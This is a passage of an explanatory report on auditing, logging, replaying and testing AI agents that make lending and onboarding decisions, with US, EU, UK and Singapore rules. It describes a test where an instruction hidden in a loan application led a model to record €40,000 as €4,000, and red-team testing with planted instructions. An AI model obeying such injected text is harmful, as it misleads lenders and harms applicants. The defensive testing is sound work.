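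| Time spent | 19 minutes; opened the accounts, invoice and statements | Why |
| Changes | Deleted "short trading history" from the reasons, because the policy accepts two years | Why |
| Reasons | Coverage below 1.25; no proof of payment for the flood bill | Why |
| Notice | Full text of the letter, sent 12 November 2026 | What |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so a hash can show that the stored invoice is the one the agent read. The bank must also keep the documents, because a hash can't recreate a lost invoice. How long the reviewer spent and what they changed belong under "why" because they help show whether the underwriter or the agent really made the decision.

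The record should show the settings the software actually sent. In some of Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the requests had not included one. When a decision had changed between runs, the software also rewrote the log of that case and left the tool results blank, even though a reviewer would most want to see them in such cases.

A bank that uses a hosted model can keep most of this record, because the prompts, tool replies and answers pass through its own software. It usually can't keep the model, the software that runs the model or the random seed, and the provider may not let the bank set the temperature. Many providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and they may apply instructions or filters that the bank never sees.

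Research systems rarely keep a record this complete. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, checked studies of trading agents for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. These counts are provisional, partly because the researchers could read some studies only in summary.

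Ren and colleagues treat an agent's own account as the weakest evidence and records from outside the firm as the strongest. In their fictional example, the agent reports owning 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. For the bakery, the credit bureau's copy of the report it sent would be a similar check on the agent's log.

### Logs that nobody can connect, and logs with holes

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system that ran identity checks for a US consumer credit product. It resolved about four in five cases the same day and sent the rest to people. The system logged its agents' tool calls, but auditors could not find the calls that belonged to a given customer's case. The team then changed the tools so that every call had to include the case number, which let internal auditors trace the full chain of calls for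 any case.

Auditors found that the agents had applied an outdated policy and put some customers through checks they no longer needed. The remedy was to have a person approve each new policy version and to log the version, its hash and the time whenever an agent retrieved the policy.

Guda and colleagues also propose a check that runs before the bank finalises a decision. Each log entry gets the next number in its case, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. If software can't rebuild the complete chain, the case goes to a person. They prove that the check works provided every tool call passes through the logging layer, because a call that bypasses that layer never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

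Comparing repeated runs will not reveal such gaps either. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 run records. The records still agreed with one another perfectly, because all of them were missing the same call. Checking for the names of required tools exposed 24 of the 48 deletions. Comparing each record with a separate log, written by the software that carried out the calls, exposed all 48. A bank should therefore log tool calls in two places and compare the two logs.

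### What the law requires firms to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for credit-assessment systems.

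*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log captures the complete decision when several agents are involved. A bank could therefore have logs for each agent and still be unable to reconstruct a refusal.

In the US, Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice of its decision and the reasons. An agent's tool replies and handoffs probably count as recorded information, but it is less clear whether the prompts and the model version do. If a lender decides by computer using only certain items entered from the application form, the official commentary lets it keep just those items. This allowance suits a simple scorecard but not an agent that reads the whole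 file.

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months after the notice |
| Regulation B, business with revenue up to $1 million | The same | 12 months after the notice |
| Regulation B, larger business | The same | 60 days after the notice; 12 months if the applicant asks in time for reasons or for the records to be kept |
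| US customer identification rule | Identifying information | Five years after the account closes |
| US customer identification rule | How the bank verified identity and resolved discrepancies | Five years after making the record |
| US suspicious activity rules | Report and supporting documents | Five years after filing |
| EU money-laundering regulation, from 10 July 2027 | Customer checks and assessments of suspicious activity | Five years after the relationship ends or the bank refuses the customer |

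The bakery's revenue is probably below $1 million, so the bank could delete the loan file after a year. But an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a bank without the file would struggle to defend itself. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

The US identification rule defines a customer as someone who opens an account, so it sets no retention period for records on applicants the bank turns away. The EU regulation expressly requires banks to keep records of refusals. It also requires them to keep their assessments of suspicious activity when no report follows, which matters if an agent closes the alert. Until the regulation begins to apply in July 2027, banks follow national laws based on an earlier EU directive, generally with the same five-year retention period.

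### When the bank has to delete

The GDPR lets a firm keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as necessary. People can ask for erasure unless the law requires the firm to keep the data or the firm needs it for legal claims. A bank can therefore keep a refused applicant's file for a defined purpose and period, but it can't keep every trace forever in case somebody asks for it. The EU money-laundering regulation generally requires the bank to delete the personal data once the five years are over. US law has fewer general limits, though federal rules require non-bank lenders to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legal or business need for it.

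Agents make deletion harder because their logs repeat the same documents. The model usually receives all the earlier material at each step, so a 20-step review could store the bakery's bank statements 20 times, including the names of everyone who paid the bakery. The bank can avoid this by storing each document once and putting only its hash in the log. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the document and the log stays intact. It also needs to keep the loan and account records separate, since their retention periods differ.

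A hash can reveal personal data. A century has only about 36,500 birth dates, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches the stored hash. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank deletes that value together with the data.

Guda and colleagues limited the data that left their system. Software extracted the necessary fields from each document and replaced identifying details with tokens before anything reached the hosted model. This makes decisions harder to reconstruct. If the software misreads a flood bill, the model's log will contain only the wrong figure, so the bank needs the original bill to find the error. Without it, the bank would still have a record of the agent's conclusion but could not check it against the evidence.

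### Running the case again

The cheapest check needs no language model. Software takes the stored figures and recomputes whatever follows fixed rules, such as the bakery's debt coverage.

The bank can check the model's part in a decision by giving the model the exact input it received at one step, including the stored tool replies, and comparing the new answer with the old one. Replaying the whole case is harder because the agent may make requests that have no stored reply. When Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each, it reached the same decision every time on 84% of them but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Letting the agent call live tools avoids the missing replies, but the agent is then working with new data.

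Either kind of replay needs the original model. Naming a fixed release in each request protects a bank from unannounced upgrades, but only until the provider retires that release. Han's comparison of two credit scorecards shows why the old version is worth keeping. The updated scorecard referred one applicant whom the original had refused. The stored original still produced the refusal, and changing any one of three facts cited as reasons turned it into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. The new scorecard could not have provided that evidence because it no longer refused the applicant.

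A bank that runs an open language model itself can keep it in the same way. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes, so storage is cheap. The bank also has to preserve the serving software and number format and have suitable hardware available, because all of these can change the output. The best open models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so the bank may give up some accuracy to be able to rerun old cases. If a provider won't release what is needed to replay a decision, Han advises the bank to run a model locally or delegate less.

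### Showing that nobody altered the log

A tamper-evident log can show whether a bank edited its records after a complaint. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) builds such a log for agents that make payments. The system records and signs each decision before the payment may go ahead. An auditor with the log and a public key can check every verdict without running the model.

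Arslan tested *Janus* on 50 invented loan applications with a lending limit of €5,000. When the limit was missing from the model's instructions, the model approved six loans above it. A separate fixed rule refused all six, and the auditor's software reproduced all 178 verdicts in that test from the log. The rule would have stopped the loans without *Janus*, but the log proved that the rule had been applied. Logging added about 0.16 seconds to a completed case. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a similar safeguard. Both delays are too short to justify a lender going without such a safeguard.

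An intact log can still contain false information. One application included an instruction that led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000, and every later check used the lower figure. Whoever holds the signing key can also write a consistent false history. A bank can make that harder by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor, who can then detect any later change to the entries it covers.

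While designing the test, Arslan found that an early version could count a person's approval of a payment for 100 as approval of one for 1,000,000, because it tied the approval to the payment attempt and not to the amount. To avoid a similar error, a lender should attach an underwriter's approval to the hash of the exact recommendation the underwriter saw.

### CredWise, a worked design

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents a prototype from September that keeps the sources of a lending recommendation apart. A boosted-tree model estimates the probability of default, and separate software shows which facts raised or lowered it. Another component finds the relevant passages of the lending policy, and a third answers questions about the loan portfolio from a database. An agent layer sends each request to the right component and assembles the results for a human reviewer, who makes the decision.

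The database tool can read only approved tables. It blocks commands that would change or delete data, as well as requests that contain more than one command. Neither the policy search nor the database can alter the estimated probability. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a statement came from the risk model, the policy or the portfolio data, which is harder when one agent writes everything into a single memo.

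Tiwari trained the risk model on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model had a 71% chance of ranking a loan that defaulted as riskier than one that didn't. Calibration greatly improved its probabilities, but their squared error was still only about 4% lower than that of predicting the average default rate for every borrower.

The tests of the other components were small. The best policy search put the right section first for 26 of 28 questions, the database tool passed all six of its tests, and the agent layer sent 43 of 45 requests to the right place. Tiwari tested the complete package on one applicant. The risk model's raw estimate was a 90% chance of default, which calibration reduced to 61%, well above the cut-off of 23%. To check the result, an auditor would need the raw and calibrated estimates, the calibration formula and the cut-off.

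*CredWise* stores the model, the data preparation, the calibration, the explanation software and the cut-off separately, and reloads them to confirm that they give the same outputs. That makes the risk score easier to rerun than a hosted model's output. A lender using the design would also have to store the retrieved policy passages and database results, because the same search may return something different a year later. Tiwari reports no test of reconstructing a past decision from the stored record.

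## How should an agent be tested, and what do bank supervisors expect?

A complete record lets a bank investigate a bad decision, but testing should expose most of an agent's weaknesses before it makes any decisions. US supervisors have set no binding standard for this testing, so a bank has to design its own tests and defend them to examiners. The hardest part is often determining the correct answers to compare the agent's answers against.

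### The gap in US guidance

From 2011, US banks tested their credit models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. Under its text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sound practice includes validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards. It also includes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed.

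A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

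The exclusion can apply to only part of a lending process. If an agent reads the bakery's documents and passes the figures to a scorecard, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the agent. The agent could misread a flood bill and pass the wrong figure to a fully validated model.

The OCC also rescinded guidance specific to lending and onboarding, namely its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future" (OCC). On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

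The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* partly agrees, saying that applying rules written for statistical models to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another, while examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) interprets the exclusion as a sign that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks.

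Both articles say banks should control their agents. They differ mainly on whether a bank is better off writing its own standard or knowing the examiner's in advance. A large bank with a validation department can write its own, but a small lender may not know how much testing is enough.

### What examiners ask

Examiners were already asking about agents by June. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about routine examinations by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas including lending, know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening. They also asked what human oversight existed, whether a tool could reach data it was not meant to access, whether a vendor's subcontractors met the bank's standards, and whether the bank could shut the system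 down. By October, examiners were also asking about Chinese-developed technology and control of increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a written framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a presidential executive order's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and has 16 components, including testing, human oversight and vendor risk. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, however technically sophisticated the system is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

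The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, but it shows what an examiner may look at. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the main considerations, such as monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to a September report, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

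Other changes may limit what examiners do with the answers. In August the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Wrongly refusing the bakery costs a bank little, so such errors may get less attention than bad loans. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

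### The UK, the euro area and Singapore

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model risk principles since 17 May 2024. Their definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so an agent's verdict or memo could count, whereas SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The principles call for independent validation and for more scrutiny of more important models. They formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

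The European Central Bank (ECB) added machine learning to its guide on internal models in July 2025, but that guide also concerns capital calculations. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination are more relevant to lending decisions. Under these guidelines, a bank that automates credit decisions should understand the model's inputs, assumptions and limits, let staff override it, and regularly compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidelines predate language-model agents, but their description of models used to automate credit decisions fits an agent that assesses borrowers.

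Singapore's November 2025 proposal is the closest to a dedicated standard. Its central bank would have firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Testing, human oversight and monitoring would depend on the rating. A bank that operates in all these places could use one set of tests, but those tests would have to cover agents from the start, because only the US guidance on model risk explicitly excludes them.

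### Why the right answers are hard to find

Suppose a lender approved 7,000 of 10,000 past applicants, and 350 of them defaulted. An agent reviewing the same files also approves 7,000, but it replaces 500 of the lender's borrowers, 50 of whom defaulted, with 500 applicants the lender had refused. The agent's choices would have led to fewer defaults only if fewer than 50 of those 500 applicants had defaulted. Nobody knows how many would have defaulted, because they never got the loan.

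Credit bureau records can show how some refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but those who found another lender were probably better risks than those who didn't. A lender can also approve a random selection of applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 200 of the 500 and 20 defaulted, the true default rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, so the test would not show whether the rate was above or below the break-even rate of 10%. The lender would also have to wait as long as the loans take to go bad. Because default harms the borrower, the test is best suited to small loans to people who only just missed the cut-off.

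Past human decisions are easier to obtain, but they are imperfect labels. Suppose 90% of the lender's old decisions were right. One agent is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the underwriters' errors. Another agent copies the underwriters' decisions in all but a random 3% of cases.

| Agent | Right | Agrees with past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the underwriters | 87.6% | 97% |

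A lender that judged agents by agreement would choose the worse one. Onboarding has the same problem, because a closed alert doesn't prove the customer was innocent.

Serious cases are also rare. If 0.5% of files contain one, a random sample of 2,000 files will have about ten. An agent that catches nine of the ten has a measured detection rate of 90%, but that result is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. A random sample would need about 40,000 files to include 200 serious cases. If the agent caught 180 of those, the range would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

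### A test plan in order

Before testing an agent, the bank has to write down what it is testing. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), the lawyer Alexander Boyd advises documenting what each AI tool may do, which customer data it can access and who can shut it down. The bank should then test that exact version of the agent, with the same tools and instructions it will have when deployed.

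The first task is to get better labels. Two experienced reviewers decide each test file from the original documents, without seeing the past decision, the agent's verdict or each other's answers. The bank measures how often they agree and allows for chance. If each approves 80% of files, two people deciding at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Suppose the experts agree on 88%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

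(0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.63.

A third expert settles the disputed files, and the bank reports the agent's results on those files separately. If experts often disagree, the policy may be too vague to apply consistently, and replacing the reviewer won't fix that.

Next, the bank adds serious cases from its archives, and realistic invented ones where it has too few. Someone caught all the archived cases, so the measured detection rate may overstate how well the agent detects crimes that nobody noticed. The bank should also measure false alarms on ordinary files, then recalculate the results for the real mix of serious and ordinary cases. As with the sanctions alerts, a much larger share of the agent's escalations will be false in a live queue than in the test.

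The bank should then compare the agent with its current reviewers on the same files, because it is choosing between them and no perfect reviewer is available. Suppose the agent is wrong on 40 of 1,000 files and the reviewers are wrong on 60, with 30 errors in common. The comparison then depends on the 40 files that only one of them got wrong, 10 by the agent and 30 by the reviewers. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every 1,000 such tests. Had they worked on separate sets of 1,000 files, the same error rates would have been much weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 40 of every 1,000 tests. The bank should also consider how serious the errors are, because ten missed sanctions matches could outweigh 30 needless escalations. If people will review the agent's recommendations, the test needs a third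 arm in which they do so.

Testers can alter documents to see how the agent handles faulty or fraudulent files. They can make two documents contradict each other, remove a page, degrade a scan, forge a record, or add text intended to instruct the agent. They also test an unaltered copy of each file to check that the agent doesn't flag everything. A safe response is usually to identify the problem and refer the file to a person. At this stage, the bank can also run its repeated-case and matched-applicant tests and check whether the agent accessed data outside its permissions.

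After that, the agent runs alongside live decisions without affecting them, and the reviewers don't see its output. Live cases involve missing attachments, slow databases and unusual customers that test sets leave out. The cases are also new, so the model cannot have seen them in training. This stage can't show what would happen if the agent acted, for example whether customers would understand its requests for documents.

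The bank can then give the agent authority one action at a time. It might first let the agent recommend approvals, then let it approve loans below $5,000 on its own for a random 5% of eligible applications. Random selection makes the comparison fair, because the agent might otherwise get the easier files. The bank should base any decision to expand the agent's authority on results from the current stage, and a good record on small approvals doesn't show whether the agent refuses applications correctly.

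Monitoring has to measure error rates within groups of cases as well as overall, and sample the cases the agent closed on its own. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and only one of them is among 100 applications with foreign-language documents. A software update then raises the errors in that group to 20, or one in five applications. The overall error rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.19%.

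The bank also has to be able to stop the agent and keep onboarding customers. If the agent does the work of 40 analysts and only five remain, stopping it would stop onboarding too. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. For an agent, such a plan would include having enough trained staff to handle urgent cases and rehearsing how to work without it.

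A bank needs to retest an agent whenever its model, prompt or tools change. Han argues that a bank should renew an agent's authority when the system materially changes, rather than on fixed dates. A yearly review could come 11 months after a provider replaced the model. The bank can run the old and new versions on the same files and have experts examine every verdict that changed. It also needs some files that the developers have never seen, because repeatedly adjusting the agent to one test set can raise its score without making it better.

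### Results that stop deployment

The bank should set its stopping rules before it sees any results, as Huyut did in the sanctions test. Otherwise, people who have spent a year building the agent may find a reason to excuse a failure. The figures below are examples, and each bank would need to choose its own based on the harm involved.

| Stage | Result that stops or reverses deployment |
|---|---|
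| Expert labels | Kappa below 0.6; clarify the policy before testing the agent |
| Serious cases | Fewer than 180 of 200 caught |
| Comparison with reviewers | The agent's errors cost more than the reviewers' |
| Altered documents | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an applicant's file |
| Running beside live decisions | More than 1 file in 100 lacks a complete record |
| Live authority | The agent clears a person who is on a sanctions list |
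| After a change | The new version misses a serious case that the old one caught |

Repeating a failed test until the agent passes defeats the rule. If an inadequate agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. After a failure, the developers should explain the cause, fix it and retest the agent on new files. Someone other than the developers should decide whether the agent has passed, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

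### When a vendor supplies the agent

A bank remains responsible for the decisions it makes with an agent it buys. On 11 September 2026, the US banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. Under the proposal, banks would stay liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities (Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). The guidance would not be binding, and the comment period runs until 16 December (Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). Since January 2025, an EU regulation on digital resilience has held financial firms fully responsible when they use outside technology providers. It also requires contracts that support critical functions to include audit and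 exit rights.

The bank therefore can't rely on the vendor's test results alone. An agent's accuracy on salaried mortgage applicants, for example, is weak evidence of its accuracy on two-year-old bakeries. SR 26-2 covers validation of purchased models even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The same approach works for an agent, because the bank can test the agent's verdicts on its own files without knowing how the agent works internally.

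The contract should give the bank the right to run those tests, access to the full logs, and notice before the vendor changes the model or its instructions. It should also name the subcontractors, because a vendor's agent often depends on another company's language model. To rerun old decisions, the bank needs the vendor to keep retired versions of the agent or hand over enough for the bank to run them itself.

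Money is harder to recover because vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker article. Suppose a lender pays $300,000 a year for an agent that wrongly approves 1,000 loans, each costing the lender $2,000. The lender loses $2 million and can recover at most $300,000. Insurance may not cover the rest, since standard endorsements now let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap, or no cap where the vendor breaks the law or changes the agent without notice. Otherwise, it can limit the number and size of loans the agent may approve before someone checks the results.

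In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also allegedly sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement required it to test its models and strengthen their governance.

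The case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling and concerned Earnest's own underwriting models, so it did not decide whether a lender can blame a vendor. But a lender that buys a model is still responsible for testing it for discrimination and giving accurate reasons for its decisions. The federal effects test no longer applies, so a similar disparate-impact claim today would depend more on state law.

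### Many lenders, few systems

A bank's own tests can't show how many other lenders would make the same mistake. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about 1 good applicant in 8,000 will be refused by all three. If they all use the same agent in the same way, the figure could be as high as 1 in 20. A business owner refused by all three would reasonably conclude that the business was a bad risk.

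US mortgage lending already depends on very few systems. Han examined 24.4 million applications to 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. Each year, between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated credit decisions went through two automated underwriting systems, owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages. More than a third of lenders sent over 99% of their automated decisions through a single provider.

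These are conventional underwriting systems, and one reason lenders use them is to sell loans to the companies that own the systems. The market for agents could develop differently. Han measured only shared use, not when the systems changed or whether lenders could rerun old decisions, so the data are not evidence that many lenders failed at once.

Still, agents from several vendors may run on the same language model, and a lender that compares only brand names could miss this. A bank can ask each vendor which model it uses and test a fallback model from another developer in advance. That would let the bank keep processing applications if a provider withdrew a model, but the fallback could still share some of the first model's errors. Supervisors can better measure how much banks depend on the same models because they can ask every bank which ones its vendors use.
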